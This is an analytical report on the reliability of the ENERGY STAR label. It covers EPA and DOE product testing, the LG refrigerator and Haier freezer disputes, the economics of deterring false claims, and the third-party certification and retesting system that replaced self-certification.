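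Five models per category is a very small sample. If both units of each model fared alike, 9 of the 15 unlabelled models passed. Even if the models had been chosen at random, the 95 percent confidence interval for the pass rate would be 32 to 84 percent. The test shows that unlabelled products could meet the specification without much trouble, but it does not establish what share of them did.

Shipment figures also suggest that the thresholds were low. In 2009, labelled products made up 90 percent of LCD monitors shipped, 80 percent of DVD players and 67 percent of printers, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Unit Shipment and Market Penetration Report Calendar Year 2009 Summary*. The DVD specification that the auditors used dated from January 2003.

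Among the labelled DVD and audio products tested, the best used 0.12 watts in standby and the worst used 0.89. Over a year in standby, the difference comes to about 7 kilowatt-hours, or 81 cents at 12 cents a kilowatt-hour. The worst product met the specification, as its maker had claimed, but the label gave buyers very little help in choosing between machines.

The auditors thought the overlap also undermined EPA's estimates of how much energy the program saved. EPA took the energy use of an unlabelled product, subtracted that of a labelled product that just met the threshold, and multiplied the difference by the number of labelled products sold. This formula can overstate the savings if unlabelled products are already nearly as efficient as labelled ones. But most labelled products in the test did better than the threshold, which would make the formula understate the savings, so the net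 error could be in either direction.

EPA objected to judging the label by products that did not carry it. In its reply, printed with the auditors' report, EPA argued that buyers who chose a labelled product got the expected efficiency, while those who chose an unlabelled one were taking a chance. That is partly right, since 98 percent of labelled units in this sample met the specification, against 60 percent of unlabelled ones. But the label was much less informative than a shopper would expect from a label for superior efficiency. EPA disputed the auditors' conclusions but agreed to include unlabelled products in future testing.

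A tighter specification helped here, but third-party certification would not have. EPA tightened the specification for most monitors in October 2009, and the share of monitor shipments with the Energy Star label fell from 90 percent that year to 43 percent in 2010, according to the Buildings Energy Data Book's *Total Office Equipment Shipments (Millions) and ENERGY STAR Market Share* (2012).

### DOE's test of appliances

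In March 2010, DOE began its own tests, which covered refrigerators and other large appliances. The DOE presentation *ENERGY STAR Testing Pilot Verification Program for Selected ENERGY STAR Products* (Karney, 2010) lists GAO's findings and the stimulus rebates for these appliances among the reasons.

The pilot's design was much better than the Inspector General's for estimating a failure rate. The Department of Energy's *FAQ for ENERGY STAR Verification Testing Pilot Program* (2010) explains that staff grouped the listed products into basic models, each made up of all of one manufacturer's versions with the same energy characteristics. They selected 20 percent of the basic models at random and bought them through ordinary shops. If a model was no longer on sale, they drew a replacement at random. Five independent laboratories tested the products at the department's expense, and manufacturers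 could not watch.

Testing had two rounds:

1. **Screening.** The laboratory tested one unit. If it was no more than 5 percent worse than the specification, DOE took no further action under Energy Star. The refrigerator with a limit of 382 kilowatt-hours a year would have passed with anything up to 401.
2. **Confirmation.** For a model that missed by more than that, DOE bought more units, bringing the total to between four and eight. It then compared their average with the specification, allowing for how much the units differed from one another. A refrigerator would fail only if its average was too far above 382 for that variation to explain.

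If a model failed, its maker had 20 days to offer evidence in its defence before DOE referred the case to EPA, which decided whether to disqualify the product.

The Department of Energy (2012) published the results in a summary report:

| Product | Models tested | Missed by more than 5% in the first round | Later passed | Referred to EPA | Not tested further |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators | 76 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
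| Freezers | 18 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Clothes washers | 39 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Dishwashers | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tankless water heaters | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Storage water heaters | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Room air conditioners | 77 | 20 | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| **Total** | **239** | **44 (18%)** | **12 (5%)** | **24 (10%)** | **8 (3%)** |

The final figure of 10 percent for the appliances has a 95 percent interval of about 7 to 15 percent, which barely overlaps with the interval of 0 to 9 percent for the electronics in the Inspector General's sample. The appliances did worse even though DOE allowed them to miss the requirement by up to 5 percent in its screening round.

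This figure is imprecise, though. The 24 referrals include some models that never went through the second round of tests. Karney's flow chart shows that, under the original procedure, a model went straight to EPA if its maker did not ask for more tests. DOE did not test eight other models further, and if all eight had failed, the total would have been 32, or 13 percent. However, the report's detailed breakdown for room air conditioners lists nine referrals instead of 13, which would reduce the total to 20, or 8 percent. The data support only a rough estimate of around one in ten.

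Early in the pilot, the Department of Energy (DOE) told manufacturers as soon as a model failed the screening round. According to DOE's summary, manufacturers often responded by ending production before DOE could buy more units. DOE then waited to tell them until it had tested at least four units. The early warnings had kept DOE from finding out whether those models' claims were false, though ending production doesn't prove that a manufacturer knew its claim was false.

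Two refrigerators used over 150 percent more energy than the specification allowed. For the 382-kilowatt-hour model, that would mean more than 955 kilowatt-hours a year, about twice the legal maximum of 477. Both refrigerators and one of the freezers violated the federal minimum standard, and DOE sent those cases to its lawyers. Of the six clothes washers that failed the screening round, four exceeded only the water limit.

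A product can fail a test even if its manufacturer reported its energy use honestly. The laboratory may have received a bad unit, or the factory may have changed a part after the manufacturer tested the product. When DOE investigated Haier over freezers that used more energy than reported, the company concluded that a defective part might be responsible, according to GAO.

### Why appliances may have done worse than electronics

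Appliances had less room for error than monitors. Houde found that refrigerators cluster at the Energy Star threshold, whereas the monitors in the Inspector General's test easily beat theirs. If a refrigerator model's true average is exactly 382 kilowatt-hours, ordinary factory variation will put some units above that. An honest manufacturer with such a thin margin will sometimes fail a single-unit test, though a miss of more than 5 percent should be less common.

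The same cluster could also reflect misreporting, because Houde's data on energy use are the figures that manufacturers reported. A chart of them would look the same whether engineers designed a refrigerator to use 382 kilowatt-hours or the manufacturer measured 395 and reported 382. The pilot can't distinguish between these explanations either, because the summary report compares each model with the specification and does not give the manufacturer's own test records.

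The thresholds for some of these appliances were also harder to meet, so more manufacturers would have had a model that narrowly missed them. In 2009 labelled models made up 35 percent of refrigerator shipments and 36 percent of room air conditioner shipments, according to the Buildings Energy Data Book's *Total Appliance Shipments (Millions) and ENERGY STAR Market Share* (2012), compared with 90 percent for LCD monitors.

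Rebates and tax credits for appliances may have played a part, but they do not explain which types of appliance failed in the pilot. Karney's list shows that 25 states offered rebates on tankless gas water heaters and 22 on gas storage models, and none of the 19 water heaters failed. Room air conditioners, with rebates in 28 states, had one of the worst records.

Self-certification also can't account for the whole 10 percent, since compact fluorescent bulbs failed retests far more often even though they needed outside test results to get the label. Bulbs had to meet many requirements, including several on how they aged, while monitors had to meet only a few limits on power use. How hard a product is to make consistently well seems to matter at least as much as who vouches for it. Isolating the effect of self-certification would require comparing similar products under similar specifications,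 with and without an outside check, which neither the Inspector General nor DOE did.

### Why the laboratory and undercover results can both be true

The laboratory tests measured how many labelled products on sale fell short, which depends heavily on who applied and how honest and careful they were. GAO's undercover tests measured whether the program would stop a false claim, and it rejected none of GAO's submissions that needed no outside check.

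A little arithmetic shows how the two fit together. Let *f* be the share of applications that are false and *s* the share of those that the program stops. If it approves all the true ones, then:

share of labels that are false = *f*(1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *fs*)

If the program stops nothing, *s* is zero and the share of false labels is *f*, so the label is as reliable as the companies that apply for it. The table shows invented cases with 1,000 applications each.

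| False applications | Share the program stops | False labels | Share of labels that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| 20 | 90% | 2 of 982 | 0.2% |
| 200 | None | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |
| 200 | 90% | 20 of 820 | 2.4% |

Laboratory tests of labelled products could hardly distinguish the top row from the bottom row, because about 2 percent would fail in both. In the top row, the program catches no false applications but happens to receive few, while in the bottom row it receives ten times as many and catches most of them. The auditors' 98 percent result was therefore consistent with an approval process that rejected no false applications, which is close to what GAO found for products without an outside check.

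The Inspector General's staff bought their products before the stimulus rebates began, and the rebates went to appliances, so the results for electronics don't show what effect the rebates had. If new money had attracted less honest companies or tempted existing ones to cheat, the failure rate would have risen with the number of false claims, and the approval process would have done almost nothing to limit it. The process also did little to keep the failure rate low in electronics, which was the result of easy thresholds and whatever reasons manufacturers had to be honest.

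## Could rivals and penalties keep manufacturers honest?

Rivals could catch a large manufacturer whose popular product used too much energy, but they had little reason to watch small firms, and the government tested too few products to make up for this. The EPA and DOE had more faith in competition. In a March 2010 statement, reprinted in Electricity Forum's *EPA, DOE take steps to strengthen ENERGY STAR*, they called it "a valuable insurance policy" because manufacturers often test one another's products and can report violations. They added that bad publicity gave companies a strong reason not to cheat, and cited LG Electronics as an example.

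### The LG refrigerators

The LG dispute concerned French-door refrigerators, which have two doors above a freezer drawer. Older refrigerators usually had the ice maker in the freezer. Around 2006 manufacturers began putting it in the fresh-food compartment or its door, so that people no longer had to bend down for ice, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Defendants' Brief in Opposition to Plaintiff LG Electronics' Motion* (2009).

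The ice maker had to stay below freezing inside a compartment that had to stay above freezing, so these refrigerators needed electric heaters. The lawsuit *LG Electronics U.S.A., Inc. v. United States Department of Energy* centred on two of LG's heaters. One kept water from freezing in the tube that fed the ice maker, and the other loosened the finished ice from its mould. The judge, Bates (2010), wrote that both used significant energy even when the refrigerator was not making ice.

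The test procedure, which dated from 1979, required ice makers to be "inoperative" during the test. LG took that to mean switched off, while DOE took it to mean switched on but not making ice, as happens in a kitchen when the ice bin is full. The difference hardly mattered when ice makers sat in freezers, but it mattered a great deal in LG's new models.

| Way of testing | Ice maker | The two heaters |
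|---|---|---|
| LG's method before November 2008 | Off | Off |
| November 2008 agreement | On, not making ice | Off |
| DOE's reading of the rule | On, not making ice | On |

DOE's reading is closer to ordinary use, since few people who buy an ice maker leave it off. LG's own example of someone who would switch it off was a person going on vacation. But the wording was ambiguous. DOE itself wrote on a slide at a public meeting in September 2008 that the test ran with the ice maker "turned off", although an official corrected this immediately, with LG's representatives present.

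According to GAO, competitors had complained about LG's testing. DOE later told the court that LG had admitted in August 2008 that one model, with its ice maker on but not making ice, used nearly twice as much energy as Energy Star allowed. Energy Star allowed a typical refrigerator of this kind to use 548 kilowatt-hours a year, and federal law allowed 685. Twice the Energy Star limit would be about 1,100.

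In a November 2008 settlement with DOE, LG suspended the models from Energy Star, offered owners free modifications, and agreed to pay them for the extra electricity for up to 14 years, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Reaches Agreement with LG Electronics, USA, On Refrigerator Energy Matter* (2008). In that announcement, DOE described LG's fault differently from the later court brief, saying that LG had followed "a common approach" to the test but had not set the ice bin to its coldest temperature. Both descriptions may be right, because switching off the whole ice-making system could also have left the bin uncooled.

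The agreement let LG test the modified refrigerators with the two heaters off until DOE gave further notice. DOE expected this exception to last a few months, while LG designed more efficient models. But LG was still relying on it in the fall of 2009, when independent laboratories reported that some of its refrigerators used 20 to 35 percent more energy than LG had told consumers. If LG had reported 548 kilowatt-hours for a typical model, the true figure would have been between 658 and 740. Both of those figures exceed the Energy Star limit, and the higher one also breaks federal law. DOE sent refrigerators to another independent laboratory, which confirmed that some models failed Energy Star and that a few also failed the federal minimum.

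On November 10, 2009, DOE withdrew the exception, writing that it had given LG "an unintended advantage in the marketplace". DOE ordered LG to remove the label from the affected refrigerators, and in December the agencies announced that the order would cover 20 models. After two extensions, LG had until January 20, 2010, to comply.

LG sued, arguing that DOE had changed the test without the public consultation that a new rule requires. It asked the court to let about 40,000 refrigerators keep their labels during the case, but Judge Bates refused on January 18, 2010. The 2008 agreement allowed the heaters to stay off only for "testing under this Agreement", and he reasoned that those words would be pointless if every manufacturer could leave the heaters off anyway. The agreement also did not cover the disputed models.

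Judge Bates was less sure about the laboratory results. LG claimed that one laboratory had run some of its tests while the refrigerators were making ice, and DOE denied it. Bates had not received the complete results and deferred to DOE's expertise. DOE announced that the court had upheld its decision, but Bates had only declined to block the order in the meantime. Even so, LG now had two days to remove the labels. That April, DOE asked the court to throw out the suit (Daly, 2010, *DOE Tries To Unplug LG Suit Over Energy Star Fridges*).

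### The Haier freezer

GAO described Haier's freezers as another case that competitors had identified, but the earliest documented complaint came from Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*. It told DOE about one Haier model on August 13, 2009, according to its *Energy Star ratings* (2009). It had measured 955 kilowatt-hours a year on one freezer and 957 on another, while Haier's EnergyGuide tag listed 560.

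Part of that gap came from the magazine's tougher test, in which freezers typically used 17 percent more energy than their tags showed. A freezer correctly tagged at 560 should therefore have used about 655 in that test, so the tougher test explains less than a quarter of the gap.

DOE's own testing showed that the freezer failed both the Energy Star specification and the federal minimum standard. Haier traced the problem to a malformed part, stopped distributing the model, and disclosed that three other models had the same defect. DOE's *Haier America* (2010) credits the agency's Energy Star pilot with the discovery, but DOE did not start the pilot's main round of tests until March 2010, two months after it settled the case. A competitor may also have complained, but either way the case is a weak example of manufacturers policing one another.

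On January 7, 2010, Haier signed a consent decree, a binding settlement with the government. The decree required Haier to try to contact owners, repair their freezers at home for free, extend the warranties, pay the US Treasury $150,000 and report to DOE on the repairs by July. Two of the four models carried the Energy Star label. According to GAO, this was the first consent decree DOE had used to enforce the federal efficiency standards, so manufacturers before 2010 had little reason to expect one.

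If Haier's explanation is correct, nobody lied. The threat of punishment cannot stop a company from making a mistake it doesn't know about, but it does give the company a reason to test more of the units it produces.

### What rivals catch and what they miss

Appliance makers have laboratories and engineers who know the test procedure, so they can spot a problem like LG's. They also have a motive to look for one. French-door models were the fastest-growing part of the refrigerator market, and LG told the court that it had lost a significant share of French-door sales after giving up the label in 2008. Its competitors presumably picked up many of those sales.

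Rivals can only test a product once it is on sale. The 2008 settlement covered about 377,500 refrigerators that people had already bought, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE, 2015). By 2015 only about 92,000 of those buyers, roughly a quarter, had cashed their latest annual compensation cheque. Bates noted that DOE apparently had no plans to tell people who had bought the refrigerators in the 2009 dispute that the label might be wrong.

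Competitors also choose whom to report based on their own interests. Whirlpool supported DOE's reading of the ice-maker rule while it was fighting LG over refrigerator patents, in lawsuits the companies settled in 2012, according to Whirlpool (2012). This doesn't show that Whirlpool made the original complaint, and a company with a grudge can still be right about a test procedure. But a manufacturer gains little by reporting a product that takes few of its sales, and it has good reason to keep quiet about a shortcut it also uses. If LG's approach to the test was common in 2008, some of its competitors may have had that reason to keep quiet.

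A company that reports a competitor may prompt tests of its own products. Whirlpool itself paid $5.3 million to settle a case over refrigerators that used about 8 percent more energy than the law allowed, according to the U.S. Department of Energy.

Policing by rivals is weakest against small firms. If GAO's invented companies had been real and had sold a few hundred dehumidifiers each, a large manufacturer would have won back almost no sales by exposing them. It would also have paid the full cost of the test and the complaint, while every other dehumidifier maker shared the benefit.

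Finally, a complaint achieves little unless the government follows it up. In March 2026 DOE sued Friedrich, an air-conditioner maker, over a penalty for breaking the mandatory testing rules, and said complaints from American manufacturers had prompted the suit. In *DOE's Energy Star Takeover and Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift*, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond wrote that it had found no public evidence of DOE beginning any enforcement action under the law behind those rules in the previous 14 months.

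### How large would the penalty have to be?

Suppose a company cares only about money. Let *p* be the chance that someone catches a false claim in a given year, *L* what the company loses if that happens, and *G* what it gains from a year of using the label falsely. Cheating does not pay if:

*p* × *L* > *G*

Dividing by *p* gives the loss needed to deter the company: *L* must be greater than *G* ÷ *p*.

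EPA tested 160 models in about five years, by its Inspector General's count, or 32 a year. About 44,000 models qualified for the label, so the chance that EPA would test any one of them in a given year was:

32 ÷ 44,000 ≈ 0.07 percent, or 1 in 1,375

If EPA's tests were the only way to catch a false claim, and never missed one in a model they tested, the loss from being caught would have to be more than 1,375 times the gain from the claim to deter a manufacturer. If EPA had tested 10 percent of models each year, a loss of just over 10 times the gain would have been enough.

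Suppose a false label earns a manufacturer $1 million a year, or $10 on each of 100,000 units. The $10 is somewhat below Houde's lowest estimate of what the label was worth to buyers, because the retailer would keep a share. Suppose also that a company that gets caught loses $23 million, the amount LG paid to settle a lawsuit on behalf of 130,000 refrigerator buyers, according to Bursor & Fisher's *$23 Million LG Energy Star Refrigerator Settlement*, a page by the buyers' lawyers.

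| Models tested each year | Loss needed to deter a $1 million gain | Expected cost of cheating if the loss is $23 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (32 models) | $1.375 billion | About $17,000 |
| 10% (4,400 models) | $10 million | $2.3 million |

At EPA's actual testing rate, the company in this example would expect to gain $1 million and lose about $17,000. At a testing rate of 10 percent, it would expect to lose more than twice what it gained. Testing 4,400 models would have cost EPA between $5 million and $7 million a year at the prices it paid for computers and monitors, or about a third of its budget for product labelling.

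LG's real losses were larger than $23 million, because it also paid the owners covered by the 2008 agreement, modified their refrigerators and lost sales. They were still probably far below $1.375 billion. DOE's penalties for breaking the mandatory efficiency rules have been much smaller still. Haier paid $413,080 over another refrigerator, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Haier* (2018), and Beveridge & Diamond put the record penalty at $25 million. Executives would fear prison more than any of these sums, but DOE resolved the LG and Haier complaints by negotiating repairs and payments.

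Rivals make detection more likely. If a false claim would gain a manufacturer $1 million and getting caught would lose it $23 million, the total chance of detection must exceed 1 in 23, or about 4.3 percent a year, to deter the claim. Competitors may well have made detection that likely for a best-selling refrigerator, but probably not for an obscure dehumidifier. The agencies could point to individual cases, but these don't show what share of false claims competitors missed.

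The 0.07 percent is also an average over very different products. EPA mostly tested popular models, so an unpopular one faced less risk than the average implies, and neither agency regularly tested refrigerators before 2010. A refrigerator maker that wanted to cheat therefore had little reason to worry about government tests, though it still had to worry about its competitors and *Consumer Reports*.

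More testing would not have deterred every kind of cheating. Because DOE's 2010 pilot tolerated misses of up to 5 percent, a manufacturer that measured 395 kilowatt-hours and reported the permitted 382 would have passed, even if DOE had tested every refrigerator on sale. A retest also would not expose a product designed to perform better in the laboratory than at home. The condition also assumes that the company knows it is cheating, whereas LG maintained that its method followed the rules.

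Penalties are least effective against a company with little to lose. If one of GAO's fictitious firms had been real, its owners could have made $1 million from a false label and spent it, leaving the firm with $50,000 in the bank. Fining the firm that $50,000 would not make the fraud unprofitable, even if the government were certain to catch it. The program could stop such a firm from profiting only by refusing it the label.

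## What replaced self-certification, and how does it work?

Third-party certification replaced self-certification, so a company can no longer get the Energy Star label just by stating that its product qualifies. But the company still chooses and pays the certification body, and it may still run the energy test in its own laboratory.

### From the 2009 agreement to the 2011 requirement

GAO's undercover test sped up a reform already under way. In September 2009, three months into the investigation, EPA and DOE signed the *Memorandum of Understanding on Improving the Energy Efficiency of Products and Buildings*. It would require manufacturers to test every product in an accredited laboratory and send the product's details to the government before the product could qualify. The agencies also promised more testing of products bought off the shelf, in every category. The agreement did not require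 an outside body to certify products, and an accredited laboratory can belong to a manufacturer. In December, EPA published its plan for independent tests of most products.

Most manufacturers could still certify their own products when GAO released its report on March 26, 2010. Four days later EPA told them it was bringing the new requirements forward. The agency stopped approving products in most categories for about two weeks while it revised its application systems.

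EPA (2010) explained the new rules in a letter of April 14. Manufacturers had to send a laboratory report for each new product, with a cover sheet that described the laboratory's status and the test conditions and was signed by the technician and a witness. They could not label the product until EPA emailed its approval, and new partners could not have the logo until EPA had approved one of their products. *U.S. EPA, DOE Announce Changes to Bolster ENERGY STAR Program* (2010) reported that EPA had also replaced automated approval with individual review of each application. It described the changes as accelerating steps from the previous several months.

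Under these rules, someone would probably have noticed the gasoline-powered clock radio, and GAO's four fake firms could not have downloaded the label before they had a product. But the laboratory did not have to be independent or even accredited. GAO's investigators had already got a roof panel approved with made-up test results, and they could also have faked a cover sheet and two signatures. EPA called the rules an interim step.

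On June 4 EPA published a timetable, *Key Milestones for Implementing Enhanced Qualification Testing Requirements* (2010). In April the agency had promised only accredited laboratories by the end of the year, but the timetable also required products to go through a third-party certification program. EPA planned to settle the rules for laboratories and accreditation bodies by June 21 and those for certification bodies by July 19. It released the first set on June 30, nine days late, according to In Compliance Magazine's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency Recognizes A2LA*. The timetable also required existing partners to sign a new agreement in September to stay in the program.

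Third-party certification became compulsory on January 1, 2011, nine months after EPA had halted approvals.

### How a refrigerator gets the label today

EPA still oversees certification, but DOE is taking over the program under the agencies' *2026 Memorandum of Agreement on the ENERGY STAR Program* (2026). EPA expects the transfer to finish by July 2027.

A company that wants to put the Energy Star label on a new refrigerator first needs a test result from a laboratory that EPA recognises. Most outside laboratories earn that recognition through accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. The standard requires trained staff, suitable equipment, regular calibration and a record of every original observation. It also requires laboratories to protect their staff from commercial pressure that could affect their work.

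EPA's *Conditions and Criteria for Recognition of Laboratories for the ENERGY STAR Program* also requires the accreditation to cover the particular Energy Star test method, so a laboratory accredited only for television tests cannot test refrigerators for the program. The laboratory must tell the agencies immediately if anyone tries to hide or influence a result, and it must let EPA watch any test. EPA and DOE can also require it to compare its results with those of other laboratories, which can reveal whether a laboratory's measurements are consistently too favourable.

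Accreditation bodies check all this and audit the laboratories afterwards. According to ENERGY STAR's *Accreditation Body Resources*, these bodies must follow the ISO/IEC 17011 standard and belong to an international agreement under which members accept one another's accreditations.

The company then sends the test report to a certification body, which must be accredited to ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products. EPA's *Conditions and Criteria for Recognition of Certification Bodies* (2015) requires the certification body to decide impartially, take responsibility for its own decisions, and keep its dealings with laboratories from compromising its independence. The body must also keep each test report for at least five years or as long as the certification lasts, whichever is longer, and EPA may audit its work.

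A refrigerator maker once gave the program three facts about a model, but now the certification body follows a long checklist in EPA's *Standard Operating Procedure for Certification and Verification of Products* (2025). The test report must identify the model and include photographs of it, the test dates, the version of the test method, the temperature and humidity, and the engineers' signatures. The certification body confirms the calculations and checks that the refrigerator meets the specification. It also checks that the company is not advertising a better figure than the laboratory measured.

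If the certification body finds no problems, it certifies the refrigerator and sends the model's data to EPA, which publishes the list of certified products. EPA staff therefore no longer approve each model, as they did for most of 2010. EPA writes the specifications, settles questions about what they mean, and supervises the certification bodies.

A company whose model fails with one certification body might try another, so EPA keeps a list of models that certification bodies have reported as ineligible. The next certification body must check the list and look into the earlier refusal, but it may still certify the model if the company has fixed the problem.

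These checks would have stopped nearly everything GAO tried. An invented laboratory, like the one behind GAO's decorative light string, would not appear on EPA's list. A forged report in the name of a real laboratory would be harder to catch. EPA's 2015 rules require the certification body to confirm that the data came from a recognised laboratory, but finding the laboratory on the list is enough. A careful certification body might also ask the laboratory whether it tested the product, and a later retest could expose the forgery. But GAO's room air cleaner got the label because nobody contacted the outside laboratory, and the minimum requirements still don't include that step.

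### When the manufacturer runs the test

The refrigerator's maker can still produce the test result itself. Accredited laboratories report on an EPA form whether the manufacturer owns them, and such ownership does not disqualify them (EPA, 2025). If a laboratory has no accreditation, a certification body can enrol it in a program of witnessed or supervised testing. The certification body may accept data only from laboratories in its own program, and it takes full responsibility for the validity of their results.

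| Manufacturer's laboratory | Who assesses it | Who watches the certification tests |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited | An accreditation body | Nobody has to, though EPA may |
| Witnessed | The certification body | Its staff check all critical parts of the test and watch the final readings |
| Supervised | The certification body | Its staff attend at first and less often as they gain confidence, with at least one audit a year |

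In a witnessed laboratory, an outsider watches the refrigerator being tested. This makes the test independent, provided that the witness understands it and the manufacturer has not prepared a special unit. In an accredited or well-established supervised laboratory, the manufacturer's employees may run the test with no outsider in the room. The manufacturer still produces the result, although outsiders have judged the laboratory competent and one of them will review its report.

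Auditors look for signs of pressure on these employees. The certification body must examine who they report to, the original test records, any complaints, and how the laboratory handles attempts to influence results. These checks make cheating harder, because a manufacturer would now need false records to support a false figure, and probably the help of several people. They would not reliably expose a determined manufacturer, so catching one depends largely on retesting the refrigerator elsewhere.

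### Which products get a retest

Every year, each certification body must retest a share of the models it has certified. In January 2026, ENERGY STAR set the minimum at 10 percent for 36 categories, including refrigerators, clothes washers, room air conditioners and dehumidifiers, and at 5 percent for nine others, including computers, televisions and printers. Certification bodies must round up, so one with 84 refrigerator models would have to test nine. Near-identical models in one family count as one model, as do copies sold under different brand names.

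EPA may nominate up to half the models for retesting, and the certification body picks the rest at random. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing Supplement* (2022) explains that the agency takes suggestions from utilities and other organisations that pay for efficiency programs. EPA may also nominate a model because of previous failures, complaints or high sales. Random selection reaches obscure products, which EPA's own tests before 2010 mostly missed.

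A rate of 10 percent is nearly 140 times EPA's old rate. In the earlier example, with $1 million a year to gain and $23 million to lose, cheating became unprofitable once the chance of detection passed about 4.3 percent a year. If EPA uses all its nominations but has no reason to nominate this refrigerator, the chance of a retest is roughly 5 percent, which is just enough to make cheating unprofitable if a retest always exposes it. For a television, the chance would be about 2.5 percent, so the company would still profit from cheating on average unless its rivals were watching too.

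Certification bodies must now run a procedure for "challenge testing", in which someone, such as a rival company, disputes a labelled product's performance and the certification body decides whether the challenge has merit. The certification body cannot force the challenger to share the details with the company under challenge.

### Buying and testing the refrigerator

The certification body itself obtains the refrigerator, preferably from a shop or online retailer. The brand owner must name at least three places that sell it but cannot choose the unit. If no retailer has one, the certification body may take it from a warehouse. It may take a unit from the factory only when the other options are impractical, as with made-to-order or very expensive products. EPA allows this for categories such as computer servers, vending machines and commercial kitchen equipment.

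A third-party laboratory in North America then tests the refrigerator, even if the original result came from the maker's own laboratory. This is the strongest safeguard against a manufacturer reporting a false result from its own laboratory. If a product was taken from the factory, though, the manufacturer's laboratory may retest it while the certification body's staff watch. For some commercial kitchen equipment, certification bodies can inspect the parts that affect energy use instead of retesting the whole machine, according to ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing Roles and Responsibilities*.

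Refrigerator makers can also have their products retested through their trade body, the Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers (AHAM). AHAM administers verification for refrigerators, dishwashers, clothes washers and several other appliances, typically by testing randomly selected models already on sale. It does not enforce the Energy Star requirements. In 2013 DOE recognised AHAM's role for several of these appliances to avoid testing the same products twice, according to AHAM (2013).

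### How many units decide a failure

For products that qualified on a single test, or whose units must each meet the specification, the result depends on one unit. A printer that misses its limit by any amount fails. Refrigerators usually qualify on the results of two or more units, and EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing for Certification Bodies* (2024) allows them more leeway.

The certification body obtains four refrigerators at once and the laboratory tests one. If that unit misses the limit by 5 percent or more, the laboratory tests the other three, and the average of all four determines whether the model passes. Otherwise, the model passes and testing stops.

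The average may exceed the limit by a small margin, because four units can give a misleading picture of a model. If *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the four results differ, the margin is:

3.182 × *s* ÷ √4

The figure 3.182 comes from a standard statistical table for samples of four. The margin can never be more than 5 percent of the limit. Here are two invented models, using the old limit of 382 kilowatt-hours a year:

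| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | 405 | 405 |
| Other three units | 396, 392, 399 | 371, 402, 386 |
| Average | 398 | 391 |
| Margin from the formula | 8.7 | 25.0 |
| Highest average that passes | 390.7 | 401.1 |
| Result | Fails | Passes |

Model A's units agree closely, so the laboratory can be confident that the model uses too much electricity. Model B's units vary more, which makes its average less certain, so the rule allows it a larger margin. The formula would set that margin at 25 kilowatt-hours, but the 5 percent cap reduces it to 19.1.

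The order of testing also matters. Each of Model A's other three units used less than 401 kilowatt-hours, so the model would have passed after one test if the laboratory had started with any of them. A manufacturer that understates its refrigerators' energy use by 3 or 4 percent will therefore usually pass, as in DOE's 2010 pilot.

The procedure fixes the pilot's problem with early warnings to manufacturers. The certification body now has all four refrigerators before the first test, and it cannot tell the manufacturer about a bad first result until the laboratory has tested the rest.

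### Disputes and disqualification

A certification body must report a failure to EPA within two business days and before it tells the brand owner. EPA's *Disqualification Procedures* (2018) allow the agency to drop the case if the cause was an administrative error or the product missed the requirements by a trivial amount. Otherwise, EPA emails the brand owner, which has 20 days to respond and can dispute the result with further evidence.

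EPA may order more tests or ask DOE whether the laboratory applied the test method correctly. If EPA still decides to disqualify the refrigerator, the brand owner can appeal once more, and EPA will consider new information or examine the testing in more detail. EPA also decides this appeal, so a brand owner that thinks the agency has misread its own specification gets no outside review at this stage.

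Once EPA disqualifies a model, the brand owner must immediately stop shipping units with the label and stop labelling new ones. It must also remove Energy Star claims from its advertising and website, and cover or remove the labels on any stock it controls. EPA tells the certification body to withdraw the certification, which can also take other models in the same family off the list. If the brand owner brings back an improved refrigerator, it must use a new model number so that shops and utilities can distinguish it from the old one.

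EPA also publishes the model's name and alerts utilities that have asked for updates, so they can stop paying rebates on it. The agency supports regular checks of shops and websites for disqualified products that still carry the label, and works with customs officers to seize labelled units at ports.

These minimum duties don't include a refund or repair for people who already own the refrigerator. EPA can demand additional measures, and it considers how much buyers have spent when it does so. A refrigerator already in a shop may keep its label, because the basic requirement covers only stock under the brand owner's control.

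### Who pays, and what DOE tests itself

The brand owner chooses a certification body from those that EPA recognises, signs a contract with it and pays its fees. The brand owner also pays for the yearly retests, as ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing of Products* explains. The government can therefore require far more testing than it could fund itself, but the certification body depends on fees from the companies whose products it judges.

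DOE runs a separate set of tests at public expense, which it described as a continuation of its 2010 pilot (DOE, 2011). It still buys the products from shops, keeps manufacturers away from the tests and refers failures to EPA.

These tests cover products that must also meet federal efficiency standards, such as refrigerators and furnaces. DOE targets new products and new technology, manufacturers with earlier failures, product types that have often failed, and models about which it has received credible information, rather than choosing models at random as it did in the pilot. The Congressional Research Service reported in November 2026 that DOE still targeted its tests this way.

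DOE also looks for models whose claimed efficiency is far better than the specification requires. Such a model might qualify for the label and still use much more electricity than its maker claims. If DOE finds this, it can refer the case to the Federal Trade Commission, which oversees the EnergyGuide tag.

Targeting is a sensible way to catch bad products on a limited budget, but it is likely to make the failure rate in DOE's tests higher than the rate among all labelled products. Therefore, only the randomly chosen retests can give a fair estimate of how many labels are wrong.

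## Has third-party certification worked?

Third-party certification has almost certainly made it harder to get the Energy Star label for a product that doesn't exist. It is less clear whether it has made the labels on real products more accurate, because most certified products pass when retested, as most self-certified products did.

### The yearly retests

EPA's *ENERGY STAR Products Integrity Archive Page* lists annual retest summaries for 2011 through 2022, and the newest summary covers 2023. EPA's *2011 Achievements in Brief* reports 53 disqualifications in 2011, the first year, and EPA reported 87 for 2012. The overall compliance rate in 2012 was 93 percent, according to Contracting Business' *AHRI's EPA Energy Star Compliance Rate Reaches 97%* (2013).

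The 2014 figures come from EPA's *2015 Program Compliance CB Webinar* (2015), the 2015 figures from its *ENERGY STAR Overview of 2015 Achievements* (2016), and the 2017 figures from its *About ENERGY STAR* (2018). EPA published the 2019 results on its website, and its *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* gives the details for 2023.

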